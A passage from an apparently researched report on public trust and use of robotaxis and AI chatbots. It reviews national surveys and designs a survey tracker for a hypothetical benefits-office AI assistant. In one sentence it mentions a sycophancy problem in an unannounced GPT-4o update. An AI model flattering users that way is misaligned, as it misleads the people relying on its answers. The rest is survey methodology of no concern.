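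A pleasant ride also does little to relieve concern about jobs. KPBS (2026), a San Diego broadcaster, reported on a study that used the answers of 4,631 adults from an earlier wave of Pew's panel. About 85 percent expected driverless cars to lead to job losses, and 46 percent expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor. Behram Wali, a researcher on the study whom UC San Diego quotes, concludes that many people judge the vehicles by "who benefits and who bears the costs" as well as by whether the technology works. The acceptance models have no construct for how benefits and costs are distributed. Performance expectancy covers the benefits to the passenger, so a taxi driver who fears for her income could still rate it highly.

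### Opinion before and after a crash

The effect of a crash on public acceptance is hard to measure because nobody knows in advance when to run the "before" survey. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian several feet (Lampinen, *Experience vs headlines*). Cruise took its fleet off the streets because of how it had handled the accident, according to Fortune (2024).

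GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that in September 2023, 44 percent of San Francisco voters supported "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and 51 percent opposed it. In a July 2025 poll of 802 voters with the same question, 67 percent supported it and 29 percent opposed it. Strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 percent. GrowSF is an advocacy group, but a 23-point change is far too large to be sampling error.

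The crash did not cause a lasting loss of support. Its immediate effect is unknown, since support could have dropped sharply in November 2023 and recovered before the second poll. Voters were also judging both Cruise and Waymo in September 2023, but Cruise was gone by July 2025, so some of the increase may have come from the removal of the company that people trusted less. GrowSF attributes the increase to familiarity and Waymo's safety record, and 30 percent of supporters said the cars were safer than human drivers, but neither poll could test these explanations.

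Surveys taken years apart can't isolate the effect of a single event. In 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona. Gallup asked about perceived safety only in 2018 and 2025. Its measure fell between those years, but other crashes, launches and headlines could also have affected it, so the fall can't be attributed to her death.

Researchers in Los Angeles missed a similar opportunity. In January 2026, a few weeks before the University of Southern California began its survey, a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica. Only 9 percent of respondents thought robotaxis were safe from accidents, which may partly reflect news of the crash. But Thomas had only just added questions about driverless cars, so there was no earlier result to compare it with.

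A survey that is already running when a crash happens avoids this problem, but it has to be large. With 1,000 new respondents a month and support near 50 percent, the difference between two months has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, which is too large to reliably detect a three-point drop. Combining three months on each side of the crash reduces the margin to about 2.5 points but would hide a drop that lasted only two weeks. Surveying the same people each time would make small changes easier to detect and show whether opposition grew among former supporters or people who previously had no opinion.

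## What surveys and usage records show about AI systems already in use

About one American adult in 20 has ridden in a driverless car, but about half use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports the chatbot figure, which comes from the same February 2026 Pew survey as the driverless car figure. Forty percent of Americans expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and only 16 percent expect a positive one. Familiarity alone therefore does not seem to be enough to make people accept a technology.

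### The standing surveys

Pew's measure of chatbot use rose from 33 percent of adults in the summer of 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026, when 24 percent used chatbots daily. In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, but in 2026 it asked whether they ever use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up counted as a user under the old wording but might not under the new one, so the figures probably understate the growth.

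The largest international survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. They found that 66 percent intentionally used AI regularly and 54 percent were wary of trusting it, including people who were unsure as well as those who were unwilling. They also reported that 72 percent accept AI, but most people reported only low or moderate acceptance.

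All respondents answered online, and 51 percent had a university education. The researchers matched the samples to national statistics on age, gender and region, but not on education. Graduates reported more trust and more use, so the figures for both are probably too high for whole populations, particularly in countries where few adults have a degree.

Britain has two government surveys, both from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) reports the fourth wave of a tracker that began in 2021. About six in ten of the 4,947 adults who answered online in July and August 2024 had used a chatbot in the previous three months. Asked to rate the effect they expected AI to have on society from 0 to 10, 43 percent gave a positive score and 33 percent a negative one.

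DSIT (2026) wrote to 83,694 randomly chosen addresses for a new annual survey and analysed answers from 30,698 people aged 16 and over. Between November 2025 and March 2026, 59 percent said that in the previous three months they had used generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

The two British figures come from different kinds of sample. The tracker's main sample contains only people who answer surveys online, while the new survey also reached people on paper, including many older people who rarely use AI. Only 8 percent of people aged 85 or over had used generative AI. If the two figures were put on one graph, use would appear to have stopped growing, but the change of sample could easily hide growth among internet users.

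The attitude questions in the old and new surveys aren't directly comparable either. On the old scale 5 was neutral, but the new scale runs from 1 to 10, so 5 is just below the middle and counts as slightly negative, even if people mean the same thing by it. In the new survey, 20 percent of people chose 5, more than chose any other answer.

### How many people use AI without trusting it

Reports often pair a high figure for use with a low figure for trust, but the two may describe different people. In Pew's survey, 49 percent of adults use chatbots and 40 percent expect AI to harm society. Every one of the pessimists could be a non-user. When both figures come from the same survey, however, they set a lower limit on the overlap:

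*least overlap* = *percent who use AI* + *percent with doubts* − 100

If the result is negative, the overlap could be zero. The largest possible overlap is the smaller of the two percentages. The table applies this to the results from Gillespie and colleagues, DSIT's new survey and Pew.

| People surveyed | Use AI | Have doubts | Do both, at least | Do both, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 countries | 66% regularly | 54% wary of trusting AI | 20% | 54% |
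| Advanced economies | 58% regularly | 61% do not trust AI or are unsure | 19% | 58% |
| Emerging economies | 80% regularly | 43% do not trust AI or are unsure | 23% | 43% |
| UK | 59% in last three months | 74% see inaccurate information as a risk | 33% | 59% |
| US | 49% use chatbots | 40% expect harm to society | 0% | 40% |
| US, under 30 | 66% use chatbots | 48% expect harm to society | 14% | 48% |

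Some people therefore use AI without trusting it. Across the 47 countries, at least three in ten regular users must be wary of AI. In Britain, at least 56 percent of people who used generative AI must see inaccurate information as a risk. This is a weaker form of doubt than wariness, since a person can see a risk and still trust the tool for most purposes.

The ranges are wide because the headline figures don't show how each person answered both questions. The organisations could narrow each range to a single number by publishing trust figures separately for users and non-users.

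Comparing groups of people gives conflicting answers about whether use and approval go together. These figures are from Pew's February survey:

| US adults | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be good for society | Expect AI to be bad for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 14% | 48% |
| Aged 65 and over | 23% | 15% | 35% |
| Upper income | 66% | 23% | 33% |
| Lower income | 41% | 14% | 40% |
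| Men | 50% | 22% | 36% |
| Women | 47% | 11% | 43% |

The age group that uses AI most is the most pessimistic about it, but the income group that uses it most is the most optimistic. Part of the age difference arises because 21 percent of the oldest group had no opinion, compared with 8 percent of the youngest. Among those who gave an opinion, 52 percent of the youngest and 44 percent of the oldest expected harm. These group comparisons don't show whether young people who use AI are more or less worried than young people who don't.

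Men and women are about equally likely to use chatbots, although women are clearly more pessimistic. However, 27 percent of men use them daily, compared with 20 percent of women (Pew Research Center, 2026). General attitudes may therefore have more to do with how often people use chatbots than with whether they use them, but differences between men's and women's jobs could also produce this pattern.

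Confidence in institutions seems even less closely related to use. In a model by Gillespie and colleagues, confidence in institutions and in current safeguards had the strongest influence on trust, ahead of the expected benefits, but the model covers only trust and acceptance, not use. In the United States, 74 percent of Democrats and 61 percent of Republicans have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI, yet 50 percent of Democrats and 49 percent of Republicans use chatbots. The share with little or no confidence rose by 20 points among Democrats in less than two years and fell by nine among Republicans, so the answers probably reflect views of the government in office as much as views of AI.

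### Opinion over time

A second Pew survey shows that national opinion has changed little while use has grown. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel. The table also includes Gottfried and colleagues' figures for the share who had used ChatGPT. Pew worded the attitude question differently in 2021, when it asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave speech and picture recognition as examples. It also changed its ChatGPT question in 2026.

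| US adults | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| More excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Use or have used ChatGPT | – | – | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |

Almost the whole rise in concern occurred between December 2022 and August 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. Only 18 percent of adults had used it in 2023. For experience with ChatGPT to explain the 14-point rise, it would have had to make more than three quarters of these users more concerned than excited. News about AI is a much more likely cause.

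Since then, the share who use ChatGPT has risen by 26 points and concern has stayed the same. Using a chatbot may still affect people's opinions. If a first experience made new users 10 points less likely to be concerned, national concern would have fallen by only 2.6 points (0.26 × 10), which two surveys of this size can barely detect. Worries about jobs could also have cancelled out the change, since the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 to 71 percent between August 2024 and June 2026.

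Young adults have changed most. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026), 55 percent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited in the June survey, up 24 points from 2021. They are also the group most likely to use chatbots, but their concern may not come from using them. Young people have most of their working lives ahead of them, and people can worry that there will be fewer jobs without ever having used a chatbot.

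Gillespie and colleagues suggest that trust in AI fell because people learned about the tools' limitations, such as made-up answers, by using them. They compared 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, with the same countries two years later. The share of employees using AI at work rose from 54 to 67 percent, while people in most of the countries came to see AI as less trustworthy. In Brazil, the share who felt worried rose from half to 75 percent, and the share who thought the benefits outweighed the risks fell from 71 to 44 percent.

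They may be partly right, but they ran one survey before the jump that Pew recorded in 2023 and the other after it. If opinion elsewhere followed the American pattern, much of the fall in trust happened before most people had used a chatbot. Surveys two years apart can't show whether the fall in trust or the use of chatbots came first.

At any one time, the people and countries that use AI more also tend to trust it more. In emerging economies, 80 percent use AI regularly and 57 percent trust it, compared with 58 and 39 percent in advanced economies. This is compatible with trust falling as use grows, as an invented example shows:

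| Invented figures | Use AI | Trust among users | Trust among non-users | Trust overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 30% | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Second survey | 60% | 55% | 25% | 43% |

Trust in AI is 30 points higher among users than non-users in both surveys, but overall trust has fallen by six points. As with robotaxi riders, the gap doesn't show how anyone's trust changed when they started using AI. The fall in overall trust doesn't show this either.

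The meaning of "AI" has also changed. More than half of the employees in the 17 countries said they used AI at work before ChatGPT existed, so they must have had other software in mind. When Pew asked in 2026 what technology first came to mind, about three in ten people named chatbots and about one in ten named robots or science fiction. A person could trust every product as much as before and still give a lower score in 2024 because she now has a different product in mind. Keeping the wording constant, the remedy for the Guangzhou robotaxi questionnaire, does not solve this problem.

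### Reported use and recorded use

All the usage figures so far are self-reports, and people can report only the use they recognise. Gillespie and colleagues found that 90 percent of people use applications such as social media, but half don't know these involve AI. In Pew's February survey, nearly four in ten adults said they interact with AI at least several times a day, but only 16 percent use chatbots that often. The rest must have counted search engines, smart speakers or other products. An increase in reported "AI use" may therefore mean that people use more AI or that they have learned to recognise it.

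People may also hide AI use that they do recognise. More than half of the employees in the Melbourne study avoid revealing when they use AI for their work, and two thirds of students have hidden their use or presented AI-generated content as their own. They admitted this to the researchers, so people who hide AI use from a manager don't necessarily hide it in an anonymous survey, though some probably do.

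Even a little concealment could distort a trend. Suppose 60 percent of a company's staff use AI, and a quarter of those users deny it in the first survey. Reported use is 45 percent. Two years later the tools have become respectable and only one user in 20 denies it, so reported use has risen 12 points to 57 percent, although actual use has not changed.

Surveys can look for concealed AI use by asking employees about their colleagues. Almost half of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's rules, while three in five had seen or heard of colleagues using it inappropriately. A whole office can notice the same careless employee, so the difference does not prove under-reporting. A better question would ask each employee how many of their five closest colleagues use AI, because the answers could be used to estimate the share of employees who use it.

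Companies' usage logs don't depend on people's memory or honesty, but the user totals that providers publish can't replace a survey. These totals normally count accounts, so they can count a person with separate home and work accounts twice and a family that shares one account as a single user. They also don't measure trust. To find out whether people who trust a chatbot use it more, researchers would have to match logs to questionnaires, as with shuttle trips.

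### From intention to use

To test an acceptance model for chatbots, researchers would need to measure people's beliefs, their intention to use chatbots and their later use. Pew's February survey measured something close to all three, but never in the same people. Pew asked users whether chatbots help their productivity, a belief similar to performance expectancy, and asked non-users how likely they were to start using them. Nobody answered both questions, so even with the raw data a researcher could not estimate how strongly the belief predicts the intention.

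Other studies do not extend to actual use. The model by Gillespie and colleagues ends at trust and acceptance. Kırcaburun measured future teachers' intention to use generative AI, but not whether they later used it in a classroom. The office-software study behind UTAUT, which included six months of system logs, remains a better test of whether intention leads to use than any of these.

Pew's question to non-users does provide a forecast that someone could check. Only 5 percent of non-users thought it highly likely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months, and 16 percent thought it somewhat likely. About 70 percent called it unlikely. Non-users made up 51 percent of adults, so the first two groups amount to:

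0.51 × (5 + 16) = 10.7 percent of adults

If all of them started, nobody else did and no users stopped, use would rise from 49 to about 60 percent by February 2027. Use has recently grown at almost exactly that pace, rising 16 points in a year and a half, or about 10.7 points a year. But many people don't do what they say they will, and "somewhat likely" is a weak intention. So either growth will slow, or some of the people who said they were unlikely to start will do so anyway, perhaps because a chatbot appears in software they already use.

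Pew could test this by asking the same panel members again. It could also compare their opinions of AI before and after they started using it. None of the published results from these surveys make that comparison.

Researchers could learn about late adopters by surveying people before and after they first use a chatbot, but they would miss most users, who have already started. Roughly three quarters of people aged 65 and over don't use chatbots, compared with about a third of people under 30. Six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. A person who starts in 2026 because her bank has replaced its help line with a chatbot may react quite differently from someone who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity in 2023. By contrast, researchers can still recruit ordinary first-time passengers for robotaxis, because most adults have never ridden in one.

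### Why people use AI they don't trust

Convenience is the best-supported explanation. In DSIT's new survey, 65 percent of generative AI users said they used it to save time and 55 percent to get ideas. In Pew's survey, 30 percent of all adults, or 61 percent of chatbot users, said that chatbots help their productivity. Gillespie and colleagues found that people trust AI's technical ability more than its safety, security or effect on society. A student who believes that AI will be bad for the country can still use a chatbot for an essay because she expects it to summarise a chapter well.

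This is roughly what UTAUT would predict, since it has no construct for a technology's effect on society. If people give AI a low score for its effect on society, that is therefore weak evidence that they will stop using it.

The reasons non-users give support the same conclusion. In Britain, 44 percent of non-users said they preferred to do things without AI, while 33 percent mentioned privacy or security and 31 percent mentioned accuracy. Distrust keeps some people from using AI, but seeing no need for it apparently keeps more away. Some people may say they are "not interested" because they don't want to admit that they find the technology confusing, so these surveys may understate the importance of skill.

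Low stakes explain less of people's chatbot use than one might expect. People do use chatbots more for everyday tasks than for important decisions. According to Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 42 percent of American adults search for information with them, while only 8 percent had asked them about the 2026 elections. But that gap may exist partly because people need everyday information all the time and election information only occasionally. Medical advice is important, yet 20 percent of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, get it from chatbots, compared with 13 percent of adults who get news from them.

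These figures seem to clash with *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), which reports that 60 percent of adults are uncomfortable with the use of AI for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent are comfortable. The people who ask chatbots for medical advice could all belong to the comfortable 30 percent. Even if they don't, the two situations differ, because a patient can ignore a chatbot's answer about a rash or see a doctor, but she has much less control over software that her doctor uses to choose a treatment.

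Many people don't check what a chatbot tells them. In the Melbourne study, two thirds of employees had relied on AI output without evaluating it, and more than half had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures are shares of employees, not of uses, so they include people who check nearly everything but once forgot. Checking would let people use AI safely without trusting it, but it can't be the main reason that wary people feel able to use AI if so many of them skip it.

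People who notice a chatbot's errors don't necessarily stop using it. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes. They may check the claims that matter to them, or accept that a chatbot is often but not always right. However, this group probably excludes people who gave up on chatbots after a bad error. The figure shows that people can keep using chatbots despite errors, but not how much an error reduces trust or use. To measure that, researchers would have to follow users from before the error.

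Pressure at work is part of why some people use AI. Half of the employees in the Melbourne study felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it. But most used free public tools rather than ones their employer provided, which suggests that few were just following instructions. In Britain, 54 percent of generative AI users had used it for work and 83 percent for personal reasons, so at most 17 percent had used it only for work or study. Pressure from employers therefore can't explain most use, though it may explain why some people first tried it.

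Other people have little choice about whether they encounter AI. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. In February, 60 percent said they read them, and another 10 percent weren't sure. Someone who looks up a train time and reads the AI summary at the top of the page has used AI without choosing to, so her use is almost no evidence of whether she trusts it.

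The lack of choice is more serious when AI helps to decide something about a person. A British survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, found that 59 percent of people were concerned about AI determining who is eligible for welfare benefits, up from 44 percent in 2022/23. People who need benefits have to apply whatever they think of the software. If a government counted their applications as use, its records would show rising use but not this concern.

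Some of the gap between trust and use comes from comparing answers about AI in general with the use of one product. YouGov's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* (2026) gives ChatGPT net scores (positive minus negative answers) of +35 for its effect on how people work, think or feel, and +30 for accuracy. Net scores calculated the same way from Pew's survey are −8 for the effect people expect AI to have on them over the next 20 years, and −24 for the effect they expect it to have on society.

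The contrast is probably too large to be explained by wording alone, but its size is uncertain. YouGov limited its ranking of preferred tools to recent users of generative AI, and its release doesn't make clear whether the other scores also come only from those users. If they do, they leave out the people most likely to dislike ChatGPT. YouGov also asked about the present, while Pew asked about the next 20 years. Net scores for less familiar brands are also hard to interpret. Claude scored +14 for accuracy, but a brand that few people know can't score high even if everyone who knows it approves.

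Opinions of AI also differ by use. In the fourth wave of DSIT's tracker, 54 percent of British adults expected AI to have a positive effect on monitoring climate change and 52 percent on healthcare, while 44 percent expected it to make online news and information less trustworthy. In Pew's healthcare survey, Americans were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding insurance claims.

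## Designing a tracker for a deployed AI system

People judge AI differently depending on its use, so a survey about "AI" in general is of little help to an organisation that runs one system. The organisation needs a tracker, which is a fixed set of questions about that system, repeated at intervals and compared with records of use. Much of the ride-study method carries over, but it requires researchers to know when each person first rode.

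### How AI exposure differs from a ride

So many people already use AI tools that few can be surveyed before their first use. A study can recruit only people who have never used a chatbot, as *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) did with 61 community health workers. That suits an experiment, but a tracker also has to cover experienced users. It can survey people before they use the particular system being tracked, and ask which AI tools they have already used. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) did this with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

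The product can also change while its name stays the same. GOV.UK Chat, which answers questions about British public services, began as a prototype in July 2023. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes how its developers have since rebuilt it and moved it to Anthropic's models. Someone who tried it in 2023 and someone who tried it in 2026 may give different ratings because they used different products. Some changes are hard to notice. OpenAI acknowledges in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it did not proactively announce the latest of five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year.

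Passengers know when they are in a robotaxi, but people are often exposed to other AI systems continuously and without noticing. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions began exploring automated decision-making in the 2010s. According to Lim (2024), the department's use of it to detect fraud in benefit claims came to light only in its accounts for 2021–22. Claimants surveyed before then could hardly have known whether such a system had checked their claims.

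Many of these people never chose the system either. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* describes a welfare-checking system in Amsterdam that disproportionately flagged immigrants, women and parents, often without giving them a clear reason or an effective way to contest the suspicion. The city eventually suspended it. A survey of these applicants could usefully ask whether they knew about the system, understood the result and could challenge it, but asking whether they intended to use it would make no sense.

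Finally, a single question about trust would mix together trust in the product, the company behind it, the office that uses it and the regulator. Code for America's *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* warns that a bad chatbot can also damage people's opinion of the agency. The question may also mix several kinds of trust in the technology itself. In *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China*, Lai, Ran and colleagues (2026) surveyed 934 people and arrived at ten items in three correlated groups, which they call instrumental, relational and transparency-grounded trust.

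### Name the system, the version and the decision

A hypothetical county benefits office has 50,000 claimants and 300 caseworkers. It plans to add an AI assistant to its app in January so that claimants can ask about eligibility and paperwork. From July, some of the caseworkers who answer the phones will also see the assistant's suggested answers on their screens.

The office first specifies that it is tracking version 1 of the assistant, which explains the rules but doesn't decide claims. A product name would be too vague, because the product's functions can change while its name stays the same. For example, the US government's America.gov chatbot answers questions about benefits but can't yet file applications, according to The News International's *US launches America.gov, an AI chatbot for navigating federal services* (2026). People who accept a chatbot that explains a form might object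 to one that submits it.

The office also writes down the decision that the survey should inform, because there would be little point in paying for the survey if managers would make the same decision whatever claimants said. After 12 months, managers will decide whether to make callers go through the assistant before they can speak to a person. They agree not to require this if the assistant has reduced by five percentage points or more the share of claimants who are comfortable getting answers from it.

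### Define users, non-users and people the system affects

The office defines its groups from records where it can, since people may not know that they have used AI:

- Users are claimants who have asked the assistant at least one question in the past three months.
- Non-users are claimants who have access to it but have not asked it anything in that time.
- Indirectly affected claimants have phoned a caseworker who had the assistant's suggestion on screen, whether or not they knew.
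- Caseworkers use the assistant as part of their job and may have little choice about it.

A claimant can be both a user and indirectly affected, so the office records the two kinds of exposure separately.

The claimant list leaves out people who are eligible but have never applied. Chen, Esposito and colleagues, in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, put unclaimed benefits in the United States at over $228 billion a year. If the assistant discourages someone from applying, that person will never appear in the office's records. The office could find some of these people through food banks or a small survey that samples from all residents.

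However, a survey of all residents can't replace a survey of claimants. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, studied 3,249 people in the United States and Britain and found that claimants were less willing than others to accept AI in welfare decisions. An earlier version of the paper, *False consensus biases AI against vulnerable stakeholders* (2024), reports that American participants accepted about 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections in exchange for a decision one week sooner. Only 20 percent of the American sample were claimants, so this average mostly reflects people who would not suffer from a wrongful rejection. The office should therefore publish claimants' answers separately.

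### Secure a baseline or randomise the invitations

The office asks its first questions in December, before it announces the assistant. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) used this timing at a US state transport department, where employees answered before they received any training or access to the Copilot assistant, and again in week 8.

A staged release gives researchers more time to survey people before they use a system. The British government made GOV.UK Chat available in its app on 26 March 2026 without publicity and launched it officially seven weeks later, according to Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). By then about 7,800 people had used it. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reports that the app had 563,000 registered users in mid-May. About 1.4 percent of them had therefore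 tried the chatbot, and researchers could have surveyed almost all the others before they first used it.

The county office also randomises its invitations. Half of the claimants get access in January and the rest in July, and both halves answer the same questions in December and June. The waiting half serves as a comparison group, like the people who ride later in a vehicle trial. Caseworkers take calls from both halves, so giving them their version before July would expose the waiting half to the assistant. In July, the office gives it to half of the phone teams. If each call goes to whichever team is free, chance largely determines which callers receive answers based on the assistant's suggestions.

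An office that has already released its assistant to everyone can't recover a pre-release baseline by asking people what they used to think. It can still use its first survey as a reference point for later changes and randomise access to the next major feature.

### How many people to survey

Elkasabi, Suzer-Gurtekin and Chen (2023), in *A framework for sample size calculations in longitudinal surveys*, give formulas for measuring change with new samples and with panels. If the spread of answers is about the same in both waves, the number of people needed in each wave is:

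*n* (new sample each wave) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

*n* (panel) = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the starting share, *d* is the change to detect, and *ρ* is the correlation between the same people's answers in the two waves. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, *z*₁ is 1.96, and for 80 percent power *z*₂ is 0.84. To detect a 5-point change from 50 percent, the office needs about 1,570 people per wave if it draws a new sample each time (2 × 0.25 × 7.85 / 0.05²). If answers correlate at 0.6, a panel needs 40 percent as many, or about 630.

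A correlation of 0.6 means about one person in five changes their answer between waves. For instance, 12.5 percent might become comfortable with the assistant and 7.5 percent stop being comfortable, a net rise of five points. The office won't know the correlation until some people have answered twice, so it should also calculate the sample size needed if the correlation is lower.

| Design | Must answer in each wave | Recruit at the start if 30% drop out |
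|---|---|---|
| New sample each wave | 1,570 | Not applicable |
| Panel, correlation 0.6 | 628 | 897 |
| Panel, correlation 0.3 | 1,099 | 1,570 |
| Invited and waiting groups, panel, correlation 0.6 | 1,256 per group | 1,794 per group |

With a correlation of 0.3 and 30 percent drop-out, the panel would have to start with as many people as a new sample. The bottom row applies to the county office because it is comparing the changes in two groups, which doubles the uncertainty. The office therefore has to recruit about 3,600 claimants in December, which means contacting about 18,000 if one in five replies. Weighting or sampling whole neighbourhoods would raise both numbers.

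Even this sample can miss an effect on users. If only 30 percent of invited claimants try the assistant, and it affects nobody else, a 5-point difference between the two groups requires a change of about 17 points among users. That is acceptable because the office's decision concerns all claimants, but the office shouldn't report "no effect on users" if it finds no difference between the groups. If 200 of the 300 caseworkers answer twice, the office can reliably detect only changes of about nine points or more, so it may learn more from interviewing them than from another round of percentages.

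A panel also can't represent people who start claiming after December. Elkasabi and colleagues discuss designs that add new respondents to a panel in each wave. The new respondents keep the overall figure up to date, while the panel shows who changed. Both matter because many people can change while the total stays stable. In the 1970s the US poverty rate changed little, but a panel study found that the poor families were not the same ones throughout.

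### Fix the core questions and log every change

The core should be short enough to repeat for years. The office chooses these questions:

- "How comfortable would you be getting an answer about your benefits from the assistant?"
- "How many of the assistant's answers, out of 100, do you think are correct?"
- "On how many days in the next four weeks do you expect to use the assistant?"
- "How much do you trust the benefits office to correct a mistake?"
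- "How much do you trust the company that supplies the assistant to protect your information?"
- "How much do you trust the regulator to act if the assistant harms people?"

The wording has to make sense to people who have never used the assistant, and it must stay the same once they have. In the transport department study, the wording of the 16 items changed from expectations before employees had access to Copilot to past experience afterwards. The Guangzhou robotaxi questionnaire has the same weakness. The study of programmers' trust used the same six items in three surveys, each of which named GitHub Copilot. The office can add questions about current events, but they should come after the core questions so that they can't influence the answers to those.

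The version log records the date of every change to the model, its instructions, its sources, its safety filters and the design of the app. It also records changes outside the software, such as shorter phone line hours. Suppose comfort falls by six points between June and December, and the log shows that the office replaced the model and cut the phone hours in the same week in September. The office won't be able to tell which change caused the fall. It could have separated the two effects by making the changes two months apart, with a short survey in between, or by giving the new model to a random half of users first.

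The log should include each version's score on a fixed set of test questions, so that the office can compare changes in trust with changes in accuracy. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that the chatbot's accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest measurement to 90 percent. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* has 459 questions about American food benefits. The best score listed was 77 percent, from Claude Opus 5, though newer models may do better.

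### Link consenting respondents to usage records

In the December questionnaire, the office asks permission to link people's answers to their use of the assistant. Claimants may not feel free to refuse, because they depend on the office for money. An outside research team should therefore hold the link, and the form should state that refusing won't affect a claim. The team needs only the date and topic of each exchange, the version of the assistant used, whether the assistant answered, and whether the claimant phoned within two days. It doesn't need the conversation itself. For indirectly affected claimants, it needs to know which of their calls involved a suggestion from the assistant.

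*CRiDiT* (2026) is a testbed for studying trust in AI systems. Participants answer questionnaires before and after using a chatbot, and the log links the ratings they give during the session to what the system did. A researcher can then see which event came just before a change in trust, rather than only the overall change that the two questionnaires would show.

Without linked records, it can be unclear whether a usage figure reflects actual or self-reported use. Chen and colleagues followed 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County for 14 weeks after their organisations introduced a chatbot. They write in one part of their summary that about 65 percent of those with access used it, and in another that 65 percent "reported" using it. Users sent an average of 14 prompts each, about one a week, and use declined over time.

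That decline may have had causes other than dislike of the chatbot. Nava PBC, which built the chatbot, reports in *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) that some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot it existed. Others already knew the answer or preferred official websites. The county office should ask people who stop using its assistant why they stopped, and count how often they had a reason to use it.

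### Set the waves and the analysis in advance

After the December and June surveys, the office surveys claimants every six months. It also lists the events that will trigger an extra survey: a change of model, an error that affects more than 100 claimants, or a court ruling about the assistant. The extra survey goes out within a week of the event and again two months later, with the same core questions. Without such a list, managers might order surveys only when they expect good news.

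Extra survey waves after updates are worthwhile because opinions can shift with new releases. *In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) classified 230,576 Reddit posts from 2022 to 2025 and found shifts in trust and distrust around major model releases. People who post about AI on Reddit are not typical benefit claimants, so the county office may see smaller shifts or none.

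Before the June data arrive, the office publishes its analysis plan. The main result will be the change in comfort among everyone it invited minus the change among everyone who had to wait, whether or not they used the assistant. The plan also states how the team will handle drop-out and careless answers, because a team that decided this after seeing the data could pick the more flattering result. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports its main results for all 125 participants and separate results for the 63 percent who passed an attention check. Both sets of results led to similar conclusions.

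Under the managers' rule about a 5-point fall, the office should make the assistant compulsory only if the 95 percent interval for the difference in comfort rules out a fall of five points. A non-significant difference wouldn't be enough to show that comfort held up. With 1,256 people in each group, the assistant has about an 80 percent chance of passing this test if it makes no difference to comfort.

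### What to report together

Suppose the office passes the test and makes callers go through the assistant. The table gives invented results from before and after that change for claimants who had contacted the office in the previous month.

| Measure | Voluntary | Compulsory for callers | How it can mislead alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude: comfortable with the assistant | 52% | 46% | May reflect news or feelings about the office |
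| Intention: expect to use it next month | 40% | 88% | May only mean that people expect to need the office |
| Recorded use: used it this month | 35% | 90% | Includes people with no alternative |
| Continued use: used it again within three months | 50% of users | 85% of users | People may return because the first answer was wrong |
| Refusals: asked for a person instead | 10% | 41% | Depends on how easy it is to refuse |
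| Complaints per 1,000 contacts | 4 | 6 | People may not know how to complain, or may be afraid to |

At least 44 percent of these claimants used the assistant without being comfortable with it (90 − 46), yet a press release based on recorded use could announce that adoption had more than doubled. Use, intention and continued use all rose because callers had no other way to reach the office. Once a system is compulsory, attitude, refusals and complaints are more informative than these measures. If the office then removed the option to speak to a person, refusals would fall to zero, and the table would look better although claimants were worse off.

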